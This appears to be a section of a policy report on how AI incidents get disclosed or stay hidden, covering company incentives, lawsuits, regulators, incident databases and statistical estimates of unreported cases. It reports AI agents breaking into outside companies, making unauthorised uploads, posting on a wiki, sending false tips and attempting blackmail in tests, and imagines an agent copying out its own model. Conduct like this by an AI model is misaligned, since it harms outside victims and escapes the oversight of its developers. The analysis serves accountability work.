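Fortune (2026) reports that Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker claimed that Amodei had said Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic denies that Amodei said this. On 30 November, Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments and audits for frontier developers. Sacks objected that these were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use, VandeHei and Allen report.

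Anthropic replies that the rules it supports exempt small companies. In 2025 it was the only major AI company to back SB 53 openly, and Amodei pointed out that the law was meant to affect only companies with more than $500 million in revenue, according to The Decoder. He added in August 2026 that such rules slow down the frontier developers and leave room for smaller rivals, according to Shopifreaks' *Dario Amodei rejects the claim that Anthropic pushes AI regulation* (2026). He also says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue, or part of its lead, for its mission. *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025) presents "speaking honestly about risks and benefits" as part of the company's founding principle.

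The exemptions are a good answer for start-ups but a weaker one for companies just above the threshold. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a developer with $500 million in revenue spends 4% of it on compliance, while one with $50 billion spends 0.04%. Karpf, who takes a position between the two sides, thinks that Amodei believes what he says but that all of his proposals happen to benefit Anthropic. A rule can still be good if it benefits its sponsor, and neither motive is evidence of whether an incident happened.

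The events of 2026 only partly fit the exaggeration theory. Hussain thinks the timing of the July announcements suggests a publicity campaign, but Hugging Face announced the attack first, before it knew whose models were responsible. The German wiki would have been an ideal story for such a campaign in June, but OpenAI did not publish it. Kumar's explanation is also compatible with a serious incident. Badly secured tests let the agents out, but the agents still broke into real companies.

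Publicity about danger also has drawbacks. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders by October. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quotes Sacks as saying of the fears that "this is becoming a panic".

If companies do exaggerate, they most likely do it with staged tests. A company might invent an office, tell a model that a newer model will replace it, and leave compromising emails where the model can find them. Staff could then run the scenario 500 times and publish the runs in which the model attempts blackmail. The result may be scientifically useful, and it also makes the model seem clever. The test harms nobody, and the company can choose when to announce it. A database built from news articles might count the test as an incident, even though no system escaped its intended limits.

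A company has much less reason to advertise a failure that makes it look careless or injures an outsider. Sending a false tip to detectives or deleting a customer's records does not help sell a model. The break-ins are harder to classify because they revealed both impressive hacking skills and poor security. Exaggeration would therefore inflate the number of frightening demonstrations, but it would not make up for the duller, more embarrassing accidents that go unreported.

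Laboratories also tend to publicize alarming work when it is a scientific achievement and to keep quiet about accidents that are merely embarrassing. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group published its ferret experiments with altered bird flu, but the loose air hose in the same laboratory stayed out of the news for years.

### Lawsuits, subpoenas and share listings

In a lawsuit, a court can order a company to hand over documents it would never publish, including internal messages. The Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of wrongful-death claims against companies including OpenAI and Google over their chatbots. But a company that expects lawsuits has a reason to write less down. An engineer who would once have sent a message about an AI agent's repeated escapes may learn to telephone instead. The company then discloses less, and its own staff lose a record they could have used to prevent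 another escape.

Sacks would rather rely on liability than on government approval of models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that the European Union's strict product liability rules start on 9 December 2026. Under strict liability, an injured person must show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that its maker was careless. This removes one motive for hiding evidence of carelessness, but companies still have a motive to hide their product's involvement, since people cannot sue over an incident they don't know about.

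Government investigators can request documents before anyone has been harmed. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, among other things. The inquiry could therefore include near misses that SB 53 does not cover. But the FTC generally keeps such documents confidential during an investigation, so officials may learn a great deal without adding to the public record.

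An investigation can also discourage later disclosures if other developers see that openness mainly brings subpoenas. The FTC examines whether companies have deceived consumers, and a developer that publishes detailed accounts gives it more statements to check than one that publishes none. The FTC could weaken this incentive by investigating companies that have disclosed little just as closely. Axios reported that people at other AI companies had also received demands for testimony.

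On 26 October, 17 days after it published the Philadelphia tip and its other milder cases, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. A company that sells shares must describe the important risks, and investors can sue if it leaves one out. This gives the company a strong reason to disclose a grave incident before the sale, but only a weak reason to disclose a minor one, such as a false tip in a spam folder, which would hardly affect the share price. A company can also meet much of the duty with a general warning that its models may behave unexpectedly, from which investors would learn little about any particular incident.

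The listing could also encourage a company to hide bad news or to dramatize it. Bad news shortly before a sale may lower the share price, which would hurt employees who own shares. *‘Panic-inducing’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Moreno suspected dramatization and accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" ahead of the listing. The timing of the October disclosure is consistent with the company being honest, its lawyers wanting the bad news out before the sale, or the company welcoming the attention. OpenAI chose to delay its own listing, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026), and the delay also postpones the duties that come with being listed.

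### Developers that have published little

Meta and Google DeepMind's parent company have been publicly traded for years, but neither Meta nor Google DeepMind is known for disclosures like those of OpenAI and Anthropic. xAI and leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek are not known for such disclosures either. These developers may have had no comparable incidents, may not have looked for them, or may have found some and not told the public.

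The Future of Life Institute asked outside experts to grade nine companies on how much they share, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got a B+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a B-. Meta got a D+, xAI and the Chinese developers Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai each got a D, and DeepSeek got a D-. The grades cover much more than incidents and predate the summer's disclosures. OpenAI's agents were already posting on the German wiki when it got its B-, so a fairly good grade is little assurance that a company has no unpublished incidents.

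Google DeepMind probably looks for misbehaviour to some extent. It answered the institute's survey, and its updated safety framework covers misalignment and internal deployment. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis has endorsed a call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, but that policy position doesn't show what the company's own agents have done. Google could narrow the possibilities by saying how many transcripts it has searched, what it searched for, and what it found.

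At xAI, a failure to search seems more likely. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there, and the company did not answer its survey. Hussain notes that Musk publicly responded to Amodei's call for a slowdown with "Dario is right", but a statement of agreement does not replace a search. Meta did answer the survey, and its written whistleblowing policy seems reasonable. However, Meta has enforced a non-disparagement agreement, so silence from its former employees is weak evidence that nothing happened.

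The Chinese companies also differ from one another. The institute credits Z.ai with some meaningful preparation for responding to incidents, and Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. Z.ai answered the survey, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. The institute found no clear channel for whistleblowers at any of the three, so an employee who saw an agent escape might have nobody to tell except a manager.

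People from the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent contributed to the World Internet Conference report, which finds particularly evident gaps in how countries report and share incidents. The report does not represent their employers' views or cover military AI. According to Amodei, the American and Chinese governments are also setting up a hotline for incidents. The hotline could alert officials quickly without informing the public.

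Another reason developers of downloadable models may have little to publish is that they may not learn of accidents. When a customer runs an Alibaba model on its own servers, the customer holds the logs. If the model, working as an agent, breaks into another company, Alibaba may never hear of it. The customer would then be the one failing to report, and may not know that anyone would want a report.

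At least one of these developers has probably had incidents, because OpenAI and Anthropic both found some once they searched, and other companies also train agents to use computers. Some may have had fewer, if their models were less capable or their tests were really offline. The White House accord that leading developers signed in September encourages companies to accept embedded evaluators. If Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI did so on terms like Anthropic's, outsiders could begin to learn whether those companies had searched for incidents.

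## How many incidents the public record may be missing

Nobody knows how many AI incidents have happened. The public record gives a minimum, and dividing that number by the share of incidents that become public would give an estimate of the total. That share is also unknown, but the calculation shows how strongly conclusions about safety depend on it, and which figures companies and regulators would have to publish to make an estimate possible.

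### What the public collections contain

By the end of July 2026, entry numbers in the AI Incident Database had reached 1,618. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) groups the 148 newest entries by theme. The largest groups are scams and impersonation, with 27 entries, and political influence operations, with 25. Only 11 entries concern AI agents and cybersecurity. In a typical scam, a criminal uses an AI tool to clone a relative's voice, and the tool works as intended. Such entries record real harm but do little to help estimate how often AI systems act outside their limits.

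Incidents from inside AI companies seldom appear in the database. An earlier version of MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies the database's incidents, classified only 2% of them as occurring before a system's release. A few incidents from internal use do appear. In one of the new entries, an internal AI agent at Meta gave advice that reportedly exposed sensitive data to employees who should not have seen it. But the database depends mostly on news reports, so it is likely to miss failed tests that journalists never hear about.

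The number of entries also depends on where the editors look. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports of AI-manipulated media around an election there and then searched older local coverage. Six of those 15 date from 2025, although Atherton had already run similar searches of Balkan news earlier in the year. One person's searches about one small country therefore produced about a tenth of the entries added in three months, and similar searches elsewhere would probably find many more incidents. Incidents can also be added long after they happen, as with one entry in this batch that describes an arrest in Maryland in June 2021.

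The largest collection is the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which had about 19,533 entries at the start of December 2026, up from about 17,991 two months earlier, or roughly 25 more a day. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service gathers more than 150,000 news articles daily, and language models pick out the relevant events. The OECD acknowledges that the monitor probably captures only a subset of incidents and hazards worldwide.

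The monitor also counts many events that are not accidents. Some are hazards, meaning events that could plausibly lead to harm. Of 17 entries dated 1 December, six were hazards, including a forecast that advanced AI would wreck asset prices and a plan to put a data centre into orbit. Another entry combined a cyberattack on the Canadian government with a British test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network. The Canadian attack apparently also had its own entry. The monitor can therefore count the same attack twice or treat a test as a real attack. It also misses incidents that never made the news.

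Company disclosures are the third source. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic had described about a dozen individual incidents, plus several groups of milder ones. These accounts are much more useful than a news summary for judging how AI agents misbehave, but the two companies chose what to publish. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) points out that only the companies have the interaction logs and internal incident reports that an independent researcher would need.

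Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, had expected companies and governments to contribute their own records. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), he writes that after eight years this has not happened as he had hoped. He blames liability, because a company's own account of a failure can be used against it in court. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending.

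McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This could make products safer, but it would add nothing to the public record. McGregor suggests that governments start with security incidents, because officials and companies are already used to sharing information about software flaws.

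### From visible incidents to true ones

After an incident happens, it has to pass four more steps to become public, so the chances multiply:

visible incidents = true incidents × chance of detection × chance of recording × chance of reporting × chance of publication

Each chance applies only to the incidents that got through the previous step. In a hypothetical example, a company's staff notice half of all incidents, record 60% of those they notice, and report half of those they record. The authority publishes 40% of the reports. The chance that an incident becomes public is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.06, so three public incidents would suggest about 50 actual ones (3 ÷ 0.06). The other 94% of incidents stay out of the public record, even though no single step looks like a cover-up.

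Small errors in the four chances change the estimate a lot, and an expert could easily be wrong by 0.1 on every one. If each chance is 0.1 higher, the overall chance is about 0.13, and the estimate based on three visible incidents is 24 actual incidents. If each is 0.1 lower, the overall chance is 0.024 and the estimate is 125.

Chance adds more uncertainty because three is a small number. Even if the 0.06 figure were exactly right, an average of anywhere from about 10 to 150 true incidents could quite easily produce three visible ones.

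The formula also leaves out discoveries by outsiders, which skip most of the steps. Suppose outsiders have a separate 10% chance of finding any given incident. The chance that it stays hidden is then 0.94 × 0.90, or about 0.85, so the chance that it becomes public rises from 6% to about 15%. Three visible incidents would now suggest about 19 or 20 in total, so an estimate based only on the company's internal steps would overstate how many are missing. Hugging Face's detection of OpenAI's agents was one such outside discovery, and it led to several others.

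### What a quiet year proves

A lack of known disasters is stronger evidence that a field is safe when outsiders would have been more likely to hear of an incident.

Suppose a safe field averages one incident a year and an unsafe one averages 10. If incidents happen independently and each has a chance p of becoming visible, the chance of a year with no visible incidents is exp(−p) in the safe field and exp(−10p) in the unsafe one, where exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Such a year is therefore exp(9p) times as likely in the safe field, and this ratio measures how strongly a year with no visible incidents suggests that a field is safe rather than unsafe.

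| Chance that an incident becomes visible (p) | Quiet year in the safe field | Quiet year in the unsafe field | Odds in favour of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 0.005% | about 8,100 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 0.7% | 90 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 37% | 2.5 to 1 |
| 0.06 | 94% | 55% | 1.7 to 1 |

If every incident becomes public, a year with no reported incidents almost proves that the field is safe. If each incident has only a 6% chance of becoming public (p = 0.06), someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should end the year only about 63% confident that the field is safe. That year is some evidence of safety, but far too weak to rely on.

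Several quiet years are better evidence of safety than one, because the odds from each year multiply. At p = 0.06, ten quiet years favour safety by about 220 to 1. Such a record is useful evidence for an old technology that has changed little. It is much less useful for AI, because a record from 2024 mostly covers models that could not have carried out the break-ins of 2026.

The calculation also assumes that incidents are equally visible in both fields, which tends to make careless organisations look safer than they are. A company that takes few precautions probably also checks few of its logs, so it misses a larger share of its incidents. Suppose incidents in the safe field have a 50% chance of becoming visible, and those in the unsafe field only 5%. Both fields then average half a visible incident a year, and a quiet year is no evidence of whether a field is safe. If the unsafe field's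 figure were 3%, a quiet year would be slight evidence that the field is unsafe.

A lack of reported accidents can be strong evidence that few happened when people are looking for them. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, hospitals were watching for the disease, so an outbreak from a laboratory had a good chance of being detected. Hardly anyone was looking for escaped AI agents before July 2026, so a lack of reports from that period is nearly worthless as evidence.

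### Estimating from two overlapping lists

Biologists can estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. A similar method can estimate the number of hidden incidents without requiring guesses about the chances at each step.

Suppose a company publishes 20 incidents. Outside researchers, working separately, find 10, and 4 of these are also on the company's list. The company has disclosed 40% of the incidents the researchers found. If it has also disclosed 40% of all incidents, the total is 20 ÷ 0.4 = 50. The general formula for the total is N = n1 × n2 / m, where n1 and n2 are the lengths of the two lists and m is the number of incidents on both. The two lists together contain 26 different incidents, so 24 would be missing from both.

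The method works only if an incident's presence on one list doesn't affect its chance of being on the other. AI incidents usually don't meet this condition, because a company is likely to confirm what outsiders have already exposed, as OpenAI did with the German wiki. Suppose there really are 50 incidents, and the company responds to the researchers by confirming four of the six incidents on their list that it had not disclosed. Its list grows to 24, the overlap grows to eight, and the estimate falls to 24 × 10 ÷ 8 = 30. The estimate is now 20 too low, even though the company has disclosed more. An analyst could correct for this by leaving out disclosures that outsiders prompted, if the dates were public.

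The estimate can also be too high. Outsiders mostly search public websites, while a company finds incidents on its own servers. If only one incident appeared on both lists as a result, the formula would give an estimate of 200. If outsiders can't see certain incidents, such as those on a sealed internal network, comparing the lists can't show how many of them the company has missed.

Nobody can sensibly apply the formula to the incidents of 2026. In both clear overlaps, the Hugging Face breach and the wiki, OpenAI spoke after somebody else had made the incident public. Two overlaps are also too few for a reliable estimate. With lists of 20 and 10, an overlap of three gives 67 incidents and an overlap of five gives 40. Between those values, one more or one fewer overlapping incident can change the estimate by as much as a third.

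### What happened when carmakers had to report

A better way to learn how much a voluntary record misses is to make reporting compulsory and see how many more incidents are reported. In June 2021 the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, ordered more than 100 carmakers and technology companies to report certain crashes involving cars that partly or wholly drive themselves.

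The order covers driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver stays alert, and automated driving systems, which are meant to do all the driving. Companies originally had to report a crash involving driver assistance if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an air bag, required a tow truck, or involved a pedestrian or cyclist.

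Before the order, the agency relied on press reports, owners' complaints, voluntary contact with companies and an older early-warning scheme. NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022) calls these sources limited and inconsistent. The order was the agency's first attempt to fill a "deep deficit in knowledge", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most driver-assist crashes involved Teslas, new data show. But questions abound* (2022). In just over ten months, companies reported 392 crashes of cars with driver assistance. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) counts another 1,493 crashes, reported over four years, in which automated driving systems were engaged.

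There is no comparable figure from before the order because NHTSA had no system that could have produced one. The nearest substitute comes from its investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which identified 467 crashes after removing duplicates. The two older channels, owners' complaints and the early-warning scheme, had revealed 12 and 10 of these, less than 5% in total. Tesla supplied 259, and 421 came from reports under the order or from the press.

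If the agency had relied on owners' complaints alone, it would have known of one crash in 39. Outsiders could have found more through press reports without the order, but the agency's summary doesn't separate those from the reports under the order, so the number is unknown.

These figures also show how the two-list formula can miss crashes when both lists rely on the same source. The totals imply that Tesla's 259 crashes and the 421 from the order and the press have between 213 and 235 in common, so the formula gives at most about 512 crashes. That estimate suggests that investigators had found nearly all of them. But Tesla also files the reports on its own cars under the order, so a crash it never learned of would probably be missing from both lists, and the formula would not account for it.

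### Why the car figures may not transfer to AI

Even a compulsory count depends on what companies can detect. Tesla accounted for 273 of the first 392 reported crashes involving driver-assist systems, and Honda was second with 90, according to The Drive's *Tesla Autopilot Crashed Much More Than Other Driver-Assist Systems*. Tesla had about 830,000 cars with these systems on American roads, far more than most rivals. It also received data from them in real time, while other makers sometimes didn't learn of a crash for months, according to South China Morning Post's *US likely to single out Tesla for crashes involving Autopilot*. Companies don't have to report how many miles their cars drive, so NHTSA warned against using the figures to compare makers' safety.

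An AI developer that reads its logs can, like Tesla, learn of accidents without waiting for a customer to complain. A developer whose customers run its models on their own servers is more like the other carmakers, and may hear of an accident only through a complaint.

A legal duty to report does not guarantee full reporting either. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025), Consumer Reports alleges that many companies "drastically underreported" crashes under the order. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines. It adds that companies can report only the events they are equipped to notice.

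Changes to reporting rules can also make counts from different years hard to compare. Since June 2025, NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* has no longer required companies to report a driver-assistance crash merely because a car was towed, and it requires reports of minor crashes involving automated driving systems only when property damage exceeds a threshold. A fall in the count after that date might be due entirely to the new rules.

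The main obstacle to applying the car figures to AI is that a serious crash is hard to miss, whereas an agent that uploads a confidential file may leave only a line in a log. The crash order also requires almost no judgement, because a company only has to check whether an air bag inflated. But under California's frontier AI law, a company may have to decide whether a model was deceptive and whether it raised the risk of catastrophe. Regulators could write a simpler rule for AI, such as requiring a report whenever an agent runs commands on a machine that nobody assigned to it.

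The public can also download individual crash reports that name the company, though companies may ask to keep some details confidential. The state AI laws provide only for anonymised annual summaries, so even if they prompt many new reports, outsiders may not be able to tell how many of the incidents were already public. They would need that number to measure what the old record missed.

### Severe incidents and better reporting

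Using a single multiplier to estimate the total number of incidents from the public ones would be misleading, because severe incidents are more likely to become public. Suppose a field has 95 minor incidents, each with a 2% chance of becoming public, and five severe ones, each with a 60% chance. Outsiders would see about two minor incidents and three severe ones, and might conclude that most incidents are severe. The average chance of becoming public is 4.9%, so somebody who divided the three severe incidents by that average would estimate about 61 severe incidents instead of five.

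The Autopilot figures partly fit this pattern. Owners' complaints revealed two of the 13 fatal crashes (15%) but less than 3% of all crashes. The reports from the order and the press showed the opposite, covering 90% of all crashes but only nine of the 13 fatal ones (69%), perhaps because some of the fatal crashes happened before the order. With so few fatal crashes, one or two cases could change these percentages a lot.

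The public record of severe AI incidents is likely to be more complete for those with obvious victims than for near misses, which could have done severe harm and would be the best warning of a disaster. If an agent shuts down a hospital's computers, the public will hear about it, although perhaps not that an AI agent was responsible. If an agent tries to copy its own model out of the company and fails only because of a mistyped address, nobody outside the company would notice.

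Better reporting can also make a field look more dangerous while it is becoming safer. In the earlier example, 50 incidents, each with a 6% chance of becoming public, produced three visible ones. If only 33 happen the next year but the chance of becoming public doubles to 12%, outsiders will see about four. The same problem arose with American reports on select agents and with Canadian reports of laboratory exposures.

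Recent AI figures are hard to interpret for this reason. Booth (2026) wrote in TIME that reports of AI incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. The AI Incident Database added 108 entries in the three months to January 2026, 109 in the next three and 148 in the three after that. Part of the last increase came from the search in Kosovo. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all news about AI. None of these figures measures accidents per task or per hour of use.

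Comparing serious incidents with minor ones can help show whether a rise in reported incidents comes from better reporting or more dangerous systems. If reporting has improved, minor incidents should rise faster than serious ones, because most serious ones were already public. If the systems have become more dangerous, serious incidents should rise at least as fast as minor ones. This test requires consistent severity ratings, but companies gave the severity of injuries for only 98 of the first 392 reported driver-assistance crashes.

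### Why hidden failures are partly good news

The best argument against treating every hidden near miss as proof of danger is that if many incidents have happened without a catastrophe, most must be survivable. This argument is partly right.

Suppose outsiders know of three incidents, none of which ended in disaster. They can't infer much from that, because even if each incident had a 60% chance of becoming a disaster, all three would end harmlessly about 6% of the time. Now suppose they learn that there were 50 incidents, again with no disaster. If each had even a 6% chance of becoming one, all 50 would end harmlessly only about 5% of the time. So the 47 hidden incidents are good evidence that a typical incident's chance of becoming a disaster is far below 60%, which the first three could not establish.

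Previously unreported incidents change the explanation for the lack of disasters, from a few incidents that might each have been very dangerous to many that were each fairly unlikely to end badly. They are not evidence that disasters are rarer than people thought, because a disaster would have been hard to hide and everyone already knew there had been none.

The change of explanation matters when the technology changes. Suppose a new generation of AI agents gives each incident a 1% chance of ending in disaster. A field with three incidents a year would then have about a 3% chance of at least one disaster in a year, while a field with 50 would have about a 39% chance. The many hidden failures were reassuring about the old systems, but they also show that the field often loses control of its systems, which is dangerous if the next ones can do more damage.

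The reasons past incidents were harmless also matter. If agents usually stop when they realise that a target is real, or if an independent safeguard blocks them, later incidents may be harmless too. If they failed because of a typing error or an unusually alert victim, the lack of harm was mostly luck. Outsiders need detailed accounts to tell the difference, and they are least likely to have them for near misses. Other high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, but AI has no widely adopted system for this, according to Sidhu and colleagues.

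### The numbers that are missing for AI

No one outside the companies knows any of the four chances in the formula, and the companies themselves may not know some of them. Anthropic found four break-ins among about 481 million transcripts, but it can't tell from that result alone how many its search missed.

Developers could measure their detection rate directly by planting fake incidents in their logs. If a company planted 100 without identifying them to the people or software monitoring the logs, and those monitors found 70, its chance of detecting similar incidents would be about 70%. This estimate would be far better than a guess, but the rate for real incidents would probably be lower, because they may be stranger than anything the staff thought to plant.

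Estimating the other chances requires ordinary record-keeping. To estimate the chance that an incident is recorded, outsiders would need to know how much agent activity a company logs and how long it keeps the logs. To estimate the chances of reporting and publication, they would need the number of suspected incidents that employees flagged, the number that reviewers confirmed, and the number that the company disclosed. A company could publish all of this information without describing any confidential case. Outsiders would also need some measure of use, such as the number of tasks that agents attempted, to tell whether a model had more incidents because it was more dangerous or because it was used more.

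Five incidents give a rough sense of how many the public record can miss at once. By the end of June 2026, OpenAI's models had made unauthorised uploads in October and January, Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems in January and April, and OpenAI's agents had spent a month posting on the German wiki. At that point, outsiders had not connected any of them with the companies.

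The list covers only incidents that came out late. It leaves out any that the companies disclosed promptly and any that are still hidden, so it doesn't show that the chance of visibility was zero. It also can't be used to calculate a multiplier for June 2026, let alone for December, by which time both companies were searching their records and volunteers were searching the web. At present, it would be a guess to say either that AI has had 10 or 50 times as many incidents as the public knows about or that the public already knows about most of them.
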